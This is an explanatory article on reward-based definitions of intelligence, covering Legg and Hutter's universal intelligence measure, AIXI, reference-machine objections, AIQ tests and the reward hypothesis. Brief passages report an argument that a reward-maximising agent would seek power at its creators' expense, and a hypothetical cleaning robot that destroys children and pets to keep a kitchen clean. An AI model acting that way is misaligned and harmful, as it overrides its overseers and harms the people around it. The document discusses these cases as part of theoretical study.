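# Reward-based definitions of intelligence and their assumptions about actions, episodes and goals

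## What agents, rewards, steps and episodes are

A reward-based definition of intelligence counts an agent as intelligent to the degree that it collects reward, a number standing for success, across many different environments. The best-known such definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They wanted a measure that would apply to people, dogs, flies, robots and disembodied programs alike, so it could not depend on a particular body, set of senses or language. They took their framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies how to learn from reward and penalty by trial and error. In that framework, an agent takes one action at a time and receives a reward after each. Much of the dispute about reward-based definitions concerns how well this framework fits real activity.

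### The loop

The agent is whatever chooses actions in response to what it perceives. The environment is everything outside the agent that receives those actions. In each step, which Legg and Hutter call a cycle, the agent sends an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The observation is what the agent perceives, and the reward is a number for how good the agent's current situation is. Legg and Hutter restrict rewards to values between 0 and 1.

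Their illustration is the Two Coins Game. At each step someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses how many heads will show. A player who guesses right keeps both coins, a reward of one dollar. A wrong guess earns nothing. The game then goes on with new coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, and the settled coins are the observation. The environment is whatever tosses the coins and pays out the winnings. Two fair coins show exactly one head half the time, and two heads or no heads a quarter of the time each. So guessing "one" earns an average of $0.50 a step, while guessing "zero" or "two" earns $0.25.

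The history is the full sequence of observations, rewards and actions so far. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from the history, in general by giving a probability to each possible action. "Always guess one" is a policy that ignores the history, and with fair coins no policy does better. If each coin instead lands heads with probability p, guessing "two" wins with probability p² and guessing "one" with probability 2p(1 − p), so "two" is the better guess when p is above two thirds. At p = 0.8 it earns an average of 0.64 a step, against 0.32 for "one". The player isn't told p but can estimate it from the history by counting heads. So although the definition doesn't include learning, agents that learn collect more reward in an unfamiliar environment.

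The value of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward there, V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …), where r₁ is the reward at the first step and E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Over ten rounds with fair coins, "always guess one" has a value of 5 and "always guess two" has a value of 2.5. If the game never stops, both sums grow without limit and can't be used to compare the two policies. The usual remedy is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a reward of 0.7 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.42.

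Activity often comes in stretches with a beginning and an end, such as one play of a game or one trip through a maze. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, calls each stretch an "episode". After an episode, the task resets to a standard starting point, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. Other tasks, such as running an industrial process, continue without episodes. Whoever sets the task has some choice between the two forms. In one of the chapter's examples, a cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole from falling over. The designer can treat each attempt as an episode and give a reward of +1 for each step on which the pole stays up, or treat all the attempts as one continuing task, with discounting and a reward of −1 at each fall. Either way, the agent does best by keeping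 the pole up as long as possible.

Sutton and Barto leave open what counts as a step or an action. Steps need not be equal intervals of time, and actions can be anything from setting the voltages in a robot's motors to deciding whether to go to graduate school. In an exercise on driving, they ask whether the driver's actions are movements of the pedals and wheel, twitches of the muscles, torques on the tires or choices of destination, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer. The boundary between agent and environment can also vary. They count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. They put the reward there too, even when a brain computes it, because the reward defines the task, and an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task.

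Legg and Hutter let a policy draw on the whole history, while Sutton and Barto's textbook mostly simplifies the history to a state, a summary that contains everything in the past that affects the future. A reward that depends only on the current state and action is called a Markov reward.

### Where the definitions come from

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions of intelligence, nearly all from individual psychologists, rather than from reinforcement learning. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, wrote of judgement, good sense and "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances". David Wechsler's definition included acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment, and Robert Sternberg's was skill in achieving whatever one wants in life. In all ten, Legg and Hutter found an individual that interacts with surroundings it does not fully know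 and does well or badly relative to some goal. They condensed this into a single phrase, the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter picked those ten definitions because they take a similar view, which partly explains the agreement. The some 70 definitions in their larger survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), fit that view less well. Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, which doesn't mention a goal. The AI researcher H. Nakashima defined it as processing information properly in a complex environment. Nakashima added that the criteria of "properly" do not exist beforehand and come out of the processing itself, which is nearly the opposite of having a goal fixed in advance.

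Legg and Hutter use a numerical reward to tell an agent what its goal is, much as animal trainers use treats. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would require the agent to understand language, which a general measure cannot assume. The agent always seeks more reward, but its goal in a broader sense can be anything, because the environment determines what earns the reward.

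Engineers already knew this loop from control theory, where a controller sends control signals to a "plant", the system it governs. Legg and Hutter note that renaming the parts turns one scheme into the other. However, in AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton distinguished a system that holds a quantity steady from a reward maximiser. He said the first is told what to do and tries to drive errors to zero, while the second has to work out for itself what to do.

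Sutton's definition comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes strength, speed and good equipment. But when asked in the same text for a solid definition that doesn't refer to human intelligence, McCarthy answered "Not yet", because nobody could say in general which kinds of computation should be called intelligent. He was interested in mechanisms, whereas Legg and Hutter focus on results and treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has.

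McCarthy's phrase also leaves open what it means to have a goal. Andy Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on a short essay by Sutton, gives an answer that Sutton adapted from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is that a system has a goal when an observer understands it better through its outcomes than through its mechanism. Thinking of a thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm is useful to the resident of a house, but not to the technician who repairs it. Sutton then replaces the goal with reward, a step that McCarthy did not take and that Sutton's definition mostly depends on. He told AIhub that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

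### Three claims about reward

People often conflate three claims about reward and intelligence: that intelligence consists in maximising reward, that maximising reward explains the intelligence of animals and people, and that it is a good way to build intelligent machines. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

Legg and Hutter use reward to define intelligence. Their measure depends only on what an agent achieves, and the agent may be an algorithm or a person pushing buttons. A program trained purely to imitate people, without any reward, would score well if it collected plenty of reward in many environments.

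The claim about explanation comes from *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Sutton and colleagues, 2021), which hypothesises that intelligence and all its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A squirrel that acts to keep hunger down, for example, has to recognise good nuts, plan where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them, so perception, planning, memory and social skill all follow from one simple aim. The hypothesis risks being empty, because for any behaviour one can invent a reward that the behaviour maximises. Silver and colleagues recognise this and make a stronger claim, that the abilities appear as by-products of pursuing plain, practical rewards such as food. This version is about the world and could be wrong. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) argues that it is wrong, and traces it to behaviourism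 and to the economists' picture of people as maximisers of gain.

Silver and colleagues make a separate conjecture about machines, that an agent learning by trial and error to maximise reward would develop general intelligence if its environment were rich enough. Sutton also separated the two claims in the interview, saying that reward is enough for the problem, "not for the solution". Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, read Silver and colleagues as claiming both that reward maximisation underpins all intelligence and that it is a suitable basis for artificial general intelligence.

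### When a misfit counts against a definition

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is an example of what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called "explication". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes this as replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for some purpose. An explication can be more or less satisfactory, but it can't be correct or false as an empirical theory can. Carnap judged explications by four tests.

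Similarity requires that the new concept work in most cases where people used the old one, although Carnap allowed considerable differences. Exactness requires precise rules of use that connect the concept with the rest of science. A fruitful concept helps people state general laws. Simplicity comes last, and mainly decides between candidates that do about equally well on the other criteria. Carnap's example was the word "fish". Common speech once included whales, but zoologists left them out, which made the new concept less similar to the old one but more useful to biologists.

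Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies the four tests to six definitions of intelligence, including reward maximisation, and favours one based on prediction. Chen uses extreme cases to show how the tests can conflict. The time someone takes to run 100 metres is a simple and exact measure, but it has nothing to do with intelligence. Speed at solving a thousand equations is closer to what people mean by intelligence, but still far from it. Chen concludes that a definition is inadequate if it seriously fails any one test, however well it does on the others.

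Suppose a critic shows that a person cooking dinner does not perform separate actions one after another and receives no score along the way. If reward is supposed to explain human intelligence, this is direct evidence against that explanation. If reward is supposed to be a good way to build machines, the observation hardly matters, because the test is whether the machines work. If reward is used to define intelligence, the misfit makes the definition less similar to the ordinary concept, but its exactness or fruitfulness may make up for that. The objection is serious if the misfit affects ordinary, central cases of intelligent activity, if it changes which agents count as more intelligent, or if an equally exact definition avoids it. For example, dividing cooking into one-second steps might describe it badly but still rank good cooks above bad ones.

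Peter Strawson objected more generally that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that a clearer language replaces them with better problems. The strength of that reply depends on how good the replacement is. Carnap found that people used "probability" for both the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no single concept would cover both. "Intelligence" may similarly refer to both skill in reaching a given goal and good sense about which goals to have, which Binet's "judgement" seems to include. An exact account of the skill would then not explain the good sense.

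### What the loop assumes

Chess and Go seem to fit the loop best because they have separate moves, a clear result and a fresh board for every game. Applying the loop to intelligent activity in general requires five assumptions, any of which can be false even if the others hold.

1. A single number can stand for any goal, including goals that seem to pull in different directions.
2. Activity divides into separate actions, with an observation and a reward after each. Legg and Hutter say of the turn-taking only that it "is not a serious restriction".
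3. Rewards received at different times add up to one total, with or without discounting. Where learning depends on episodes, the agent can also start again from a reset.
4. The agent stands apart from its world. Actions go out and perceptions come in, but nothing in the environment can damage or rewrite the rule by which the agent chooses.
5. The goal exists before the activity starts, and nothing the agent does or learns along the way changes what counts as success.

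## Legg and Hutter's formal definition of intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned their phrase about achieving goals in a wide range of environments into an equation. An agent's score is the total reward it can expect in an environment, averaged over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Most of the technical criticism concerns these weights, which, unlike the rewards and totals, do not come from standard reinforcement learning.

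### Building the formula

The agent chooses each action from a finite set, such as left, right, up and down. The environment returns a perception from another finite set. Each perception pairs an observation with a reward, for example "warm" with 1.0 or "hot" with 0.3. In the formula, π stands for the agent's policy and μ for the environment, which assigns a probability to each possible next perception. Both can depend on the whole history, so an environment may reward an action only if the agent took a particular action a thousand steps earlier.

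Legg and Hutter allow only computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate. Without this limit, some environments would have no finite description, and nobody could test an agent in them. A computable environment can still be random, because the program only has to calculate the probability of each outcome, such as one half for each side of a tossed coin. Legg and Hutter also require that the total reward in an environment never exceed 1, so the value V(π, μ), the agent's expected total reward, needs no discounting.

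There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, which they justify with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, so a preference for simplicity is already part of what these tests measure. An agent with this preference will do better on average if simple environments count for more, although it may be unlucky in a particular case.

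Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing on some fixed general-purpose computer, the "reference machine". A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it. An irregular string of the same length has a high K because the program has to contain more or less the whole string. Each environment μ has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1024 and an 11-bit environment a weight of 1/2048. An environment that is complex in this sense can still be easy, since it can produce endlessly intricate observations and give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

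The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the admitted environments. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, made a more specific objection. Shorter programs are better when they are answers, as in sequence prediction, but programs in the intelligence measure are questions, and longer ones pose harder questions that arguably deserve more weight. Hibbard also saw a limit to this objection. If the total weight is finite and there are infinitely many environments, the weights must shrink towards zero as complexity grows.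 Simple environments must therefore be favoured to some extent in the long run, but the weight doesn't have to halve with every extra bit.

### A worked example

Legg and Hutter describe two small environments that show how the formula scores different agents. In the first, the agent can go up or down. The reward at step k is 2⁻ᵏ if the action differs from the previous one, and 0 otherwise. The first action has no predecessor and gets no reward, so an agent that always alternates receives 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2 in total, while an agent that repeats one action receives nothing.

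The second environment is a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest, which gives a reward of a sixteenth of 2⁻ᵏ at step k, or climb, which gives none. Once at the top, it slides down at the next step whatever it does, and gets a reward of 2⁻ᵏ. An agent that always rests gets a total of 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/16. One that climbs at every other step gets 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, more than five times as much, but it has to give up a small reward now for a larger one at the next step.

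Suppose that three agents know the rules of both environments. The first picks each action with equal probability. The second is short-sighted and takes the action with the largest immediate reward, so it alternates in the first environment but always rests on the slide. The third maximises the sum of the next two rewards, so it alternates in the first environment and climbs the slide. Suppose also that the shortest program for the alternating environment has 3 bits and the shortest for the slide has 5. Real programs would be much longer, but these lengths give convenient weights of 1/8 and 1/32. The third agent then scores 1/8 × 1/2 + 1/32 × 1/3, or about 0.073.

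| Agent | Total when alternating pays | Total on the slide | Score with 3 and 5 bits | Score with 5 and 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.250 | 0.225 | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| Short-sighted | 0.500 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.023 |
| Two-step | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.073 | 0.057 |

The last column swaps the two program lengths. The two-step agent still scores highest, but the random agent overtakes the short-sighted one, because it sometimes climbs the slide by chance and the short-sighted agent never does.

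Legg and Hutter rank a similar series of agents that have to learn the rules. The simplest keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, the next also remembers an earlier step, and the third looks two steps ahead. Each can exploit every regularity that the previous one could, so Legg and Hutter conclude that each scores higher than the last, and that even the simplest beats a random agent. The slide example is an exception to this last comparison, which holds overall only if environments where a short-sighted agent does worse than a random one carry little of the total weight.

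### The agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent that maximises this measure, AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones a higher prior probability. After each perception it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so that hypotheses that predicted the perception badly become less probable. It then calculates the total reward it can expect from every possible plan across all the hypotheses, takes the first action of the best plan, and repeats the calculation at the next step. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI needs no separate drive to explore. It tries an unfamiliar action when the information is likely to increase its later reward, and it stops exploring when it knows enough.

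AIXI has the highest average reward, but not the highest reward in every environment. Hutter pointed out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that an agent with a better initial estimate of one particular environment will beat AIXI there, and will probably do worse elsewhere. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top score isn't independent evidence for the measure. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the result unsurprising, since the score is by definition the quantity that AIXI maximises.

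AIXI's "twin sister", as the same work calls it, makes the same calculations as AIXI but uses them to minimise reward, so it gets the lowest possible score. Scoring as low as possible is exactly as hard as scoring as high as possible, because reversing the rewards turns one task into the other. Υ therefore measures ability only when an agent uses it to collect reward, and a capable agent with some other aim could score below one that acts at random.

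### Reasons for the definition and replies to critics

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that covers as many kinds of task as possible and doesn't use people as the standard. IQ scores compare a person with a human population, which makes little sense for machines that may be many times better or worse than any person. The Turing test, in which a machine passes if judges can't tell its typed conversation from a person's, rewards machines for imitating human weaknesses such as slow arithmetic. In one contest, the judges took a person for a machine because they thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. The Turing test also gives only a pass or a fail, while Υ is a graded scale that can show small improvements. A specialist such as the chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score on Υ, as Legg and Hutter intended.

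The definition also places no limits on how an agent works internally, including how much computing power it uses. Several other researchers had treated efficiency as part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter replied that if a rat had human-level abilities, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. They care about efficiency but treat it as a separate quantity, intelligence per unit of computation.

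Legg and Hutter presented the work at several conferences and answered the most common objections. Some people told them that an equation for intelligence was obviously wrong, but none explained why, even when pressed. Others said that it was obviously right and merely restated reinforcement learning. Legg and Hutter granted that the equation follows easily once someone accepts that framework, but not everyone does, and they saw their main contribution as the argument that the equation describes intelligence. Some critics doubted that the universe is computable. Legg and Hutter answered that no known law of physics is incomputable, and that even if the universe were not computable, a computable approximation would be accurate in a huge range of situations.

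The philosophical objections concern what happens inside the agent. Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in a huge table. John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Legg and Hutter reply to both that only performance matters. If understanding affects performance in some environment, the score already reflects that effect, and if it has no measurable effect, it is irrelevant to their purpose. They say the same of consciousness, emotion and free will.

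This fits their aim, but it doesn't show that people use the word "intelligence" for performance alone. A table like Block's can also score highly on this measure. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent can get arbitrarily close to the maximum score by following a finite table of AIXI's first actions and then repeating any fixed action forever. They discount future rewards, so after enough steps the remaining rewards hardly count. Nobody could fill in such a table, because AIXI is incomputable.

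### What nobody can compute

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter defend this by distinguishing a definition from a test and comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random when it has no significant regularity. No one can check for every regularity, but the definition is still useful. If randomness meant passing some fixed set of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. For practical tests, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time.

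The defence is valid up to a point, because a quantity that cannot be calculated exactly may still be possible to estimate. The difficulty is more serious for AIXI. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily.

### The choice of reference machine

Estimating Υ also requires choosing a reference machine, which the formula doesn't specify. The length of a program depends on the language. A pattern that takes 3 bits in one language may take 5 in another, and as the table above shows, such a change can reverse the ranking of two agents.

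Legg and Hutter knew this and thought it a limited problem. With a translator program, any general-purpose computer can run programs written for any other, so changing the machine lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of the translator. A few extra bits hardly matter for a long string, but each bit halves an environment's weight, so even a 10-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter accepted that the ranking of agents could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference machines.

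Hibbard showed how large the effect can be. For any environment, one can build a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces that environment, while the programs for all other environments must start with a long row of zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of one half, and the weights of all the others add up to almost zero. If the chosen environment is a game of chess, Υ measures little more than skill at chess.

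Leike and Hutter applied the same idea to AIXI using what they call a "dogmatic prior", which gives one environment about as much weight as all the others combined, or far more. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows a given policy, but gives no reward forever after the first deviation. As long as AIXI expects even a small reward from following the policy, it won't deviate, so it never learns that deviating wouldn't end its rewards. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do the same, which is worse than guessing at random.

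Prediction alone doesn't have this weakness. A forecaster who starts with odd assumptions makes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because the data keep arriving whatever the forecast was, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

As a result, an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another, and any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". Requiring that machines can easily imitate one another would not be enough to fix this. Leike and Hutter can make AIXI follow a given policy whenever its expected reward exceeds a thousandth of the maximum, using a machine that needs only a 10-bit translator to run the original one. Such a requirement would also leave open which machine to start from.

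One possible answer is to find a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to do this by rating machines by how easily others could simulate them, but the procedure gives no stable ranking. Another is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI can fail to converge on the best actions if its prior is bad, and that added exploration helps. The agent can, for instance, choose a hypothesis at random according to its probability and act on it for a while. This helps the agent, but the measure's weights still come from one machine. Leike and Hutter also found that one exploration method with a guarantee of eventual success has to take actions that the agent itself expects to be extremely expensive or dangerous.

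Legg and Hutter listed the lack of subjective criteria as an advantage of their definition. These results make that claim hard to maintain, because whoever picks the machine decides which tasks count, much as the writer of an IQ test does by picking the questions. The definition can still be useful if reasonable choices of machine mostly give similar measures of intelligence, which people can test.

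### When every agent scores the same

Hibbard examined equal weights as an alternative, using a finite version of the measure partly because, by one estimate, the universe holds no more than 10⁹⁰ bits of information. Each environment is a machine with a limited number of internal states, and all environments with the same number of states have the same weight. Hibbard proved that if no environment ever returns to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

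To see why, suppose an environment lasts two steps, with two actions at each step, and each action gives a reward of 0 or 1. There are 16 ways to assign these rewards. Whatever the agent does first, and whatever reward it gets, its next action gives 1 in exactly half of the assignments consistent with that reward. The agent therefore learns nothing from the first step about the second, and a clever agent and a random one both average a reward of 0.5 per step across the 16 assignments. Hibbard argues that the physical universe satisfies the condition that states never repeat, because some irreversible process is always under way somewhere.

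This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that all search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Some critics had cited that theorem as proof that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that it doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't give all environments equal weight. Hibbard's result supports their reply, since the result no longer holds once the weights favour environments in which the past is a guide to the future. It also means that any measure of this kind has to favour some environments over others.

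Hibbard proposed writing environments as programs in an ordinary programming language, with numbers and arithmetic, and setting a minimum and maximum program length. The minimum stops a few very short programs from dominating the score. The arithmetic makes it more likely that similar actions have similar results, as they often do in the physical world.

### Tests based on the measure

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a practical test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoided computing Kolmogorov complexity (K) by generating environment programs at random, bit by bit. Each extra bit halves a program's probability, so simpler environments get more weight. Their reference machine was BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth for random numbers.

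In each step, a BF program reads the agent's action and writes an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. Legg and Veness discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 computing operations to produce this output. They ran every remaining program twice, the second time with the sign of the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero. They replaced the cap on total reward and discounting with runs of fixed length.

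Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as expected. From lowest to highest, they were a random agent, an agent that tracks only the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning (a simple method that keeps estimating how much reward each action leads to in each situation), and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter runs, scores were lower and MC-AIXI did worse relative to the others because it learns slowly, but the other agents kept their order. Legg and Veness also changed the number of symbols BF could use from 5 to 2, 10 or 20. The overall pattern stayed the same, although all the agents took longer to learn when there were more possible actions and observations.

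This is some evidence that a natural machine can give a sensible ranking, and Legg and Veness offered it as a reply to Hibbard. However, all their variations were small changes to one machine, and they call the result a single data point. The environments were also unlike most tasks that people care about. Almost 40 per cent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and the shortest produced nothing interesting. Legg and Veness could not understand many of the programs with around 30 symbols.

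Ranking learning programs is also a fairly easy test to pass. Another group tried the harder comparison between programs and people. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had worked out the theory of a test for any kind of subject. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, explain that the group wanted such a test because psychologists' tests either lack a mathematical foundation or don't work for every kind of subject. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, compared people with Q-learning on a prototype of the test.

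Insa Cabrera's master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), describes the design. The subject moves among a few cells on a screen. Two other figures, Good and Evil, move around the same cells and leave positive and negative rewards behind them. The subject's score is the average reward per step, between −1 and 1. The screen shows Good as a star and Evil as a diamond, because a symbol such as a skull would give people an unfair hint. It doesn't show a running total, because a poor one might discourage some people and spur others on. Q-learning gets the same information, encoded as a string of symbols.

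One aim of the thesis was to check whether differences in score match the expected differences in intelligence. According to Legg and Veness, people did no better than Q-learning on the test. They suspected that the environments, with 3, 6 or 9 states and random connections, had the kind of simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. They also said the test differs greatly from universal intelligence because its environments don't come from a general-purpose reference machine.

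Legg and Hutter anticipated such a result in 2007, writing that much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses and that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. But a measure that puts people level with Q-learning would depart from the ordinary concept of intelligence in one of its most central cases, which is a serious failing by Carnap's test of similarity. A small prototype can't show that Υ itself has this fault, but it does show that abstract environments aren't fair to people just because nobody designed them with people in mind.

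### Changes from 2024 to 2026

*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, treats the measure more loosely than they did in 2007. Genewein and colleagues use the "Legg-Hutter score", in a way they call "not literal", to describe a continuum from human-level AI, through systems that outperform large groups of experts, to AIXI at the theoretical limit. They also accept that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and suggest that developers could reduce the problem by training a general predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

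Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest". A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they also suggest keeping all the tasks but giving these ones extra weight. Either change would bring human interests back into a measure that Legg and Hutter designed to work without them. Genewein and colleagues also clarify that, because AIXI is a learning algorithm, the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training method, scored over a whole lifetime of learning, rather than with a finished model.

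In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) present a version of AIXI that can maximise any continuous utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each possible history) instead of a sum of external rewards. They give two reasons for this. First, an agent that maximises reward would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it. Second, developers now train leading AI systems mainly to predict text, with reinforcement learning in a smaller though still important role.

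The change exposes a problem that was hidden when the agent used rewards. Some of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses eventually stop producing perceptions, and no algorithm can filter them all out. One interpretation is that the agent dies when the perceptions stop. Suppose that one action gives a reward of 1 per step, while another gives 2 but has a one-in-two chance each time of ending everything before the reward arrives. If the first step has weight 1/2 and each later step has half the weight of the one before, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. The usual reward formula adds nothing after the end, but with a general utility function someone has to choose a value for histories that break off.

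On the other reading, the program has just stopped predicting, and the agent doesn't know what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, and they show that the usual sum of rewards is a special case of a method designed for handling such ignorance. Under either reading, the agent compares possible histories by a single number.

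## Whether a single reward can stand for any goal

The reward hypothesis, which Sutton proposed in 2004, holds that maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward (a single number) is a good way to understand "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out that if this hypothesis is true and intelligence is, as McCarthy defined it, the computational part of achieving goals, then solving the reinforcement learning problem is enough to build AI.

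The reward hypothesis concerns what goals rewards can express. In "Reward is enough", Silver and colleagues make a different claim, about which abilities an agent needs to collect one particular reward. Their claim could be true even if rewards can't express some goals, because a reward might still express the goal of getting food.

### The argument of "Reward is enough"

Silver and colleagues also start from McCarthy's definition, and argue that rewards can represent a wide variety of goals. A single reward can combine several objectives by weighting them, set a trade-off between early and late results, and reflect a preference for or against risk. People can also supply the reward through ratings or surveys, which allows it to cover goals that they can recognise but not describe.

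Silver and colleagues' next premise is that an agent needs many abilities to collect a lot of reward in a rich environment. In their squirrel example, the agent is the squirrel's brain, and the body counts as part of the environment. The brain receives sensations, sends out motor commands and gets a reward for keeping hunger down. Nuts differ in size and shape and lie among leaves, branches and soil. Wind, rain and snow change the task, and so do the squirrel's own ageing, illnesses and injuries. To keep hunger low through all of this, the brain must perceive, plan, remember and deceive rivals. They think this explains why animals have such abilities. For example, the danger of being eaten explains why an animal needs to tell crocodiles from logs, though a separate theory of perception can describe how it does so.

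"Reward is enough" also argues that the choice of reward matters little. A squirrel would need much the same abilities to maximise its survival time as to minimise its pain. Even an agent that got a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and found a pebble-collecting company.

Glukhov disputes Silver and colleagues' premise about what environments require, using another of their examples, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. They expect the robot to learn, among other things, to encourage young children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that it could also keep the kitchen clean forever by destroying the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, a designer has to supply constraints and check them again whenever the family gets a parakeet or has a baby. Glukhov grants that the designer could write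 the constraints into the reward, but the robot's behavior would then depend partly on a human's intelligence.

This objection does little to weaken reward as a definition of intelligence, since the destructive robot is dangerous but not stupid. It is a stronger objection to reward as an explanation of why agents develop abilities. A robot that gets rid of the children no longer needs the social skill to manage them, so an environment requires an ability only if the agent has no easier way to get the reward. Glukhov also finds it absurd to expect a robot to learn by trial and error that it must not kill. Silver and colleagues allow for inborn knowledge, though they accept that it can't come from the agent's own experience. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn. A designer could build in prohibitions in the same way.

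### Which preferences fit a single reward

Bowling and colleagues asked which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between lotteries, which assign probabilities to possible histories. The preferences may belong to the agent or to a designer who observes things that the agent doesn't. Four of their five conditions for a reward to express a goal come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new.

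| Condition | In ordinary words | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or both are equally good | Having no view on whether a just outcome is better than a merciful one |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better | Earning as much as possible within a limit on average energy use |
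| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing to gain a dollar at any risk to a child's life, however small |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | Wanting rice tonight only because last night's dinner was pasta |

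Their theorem is that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward expresses them. More precisely, there is then a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each possible step t such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

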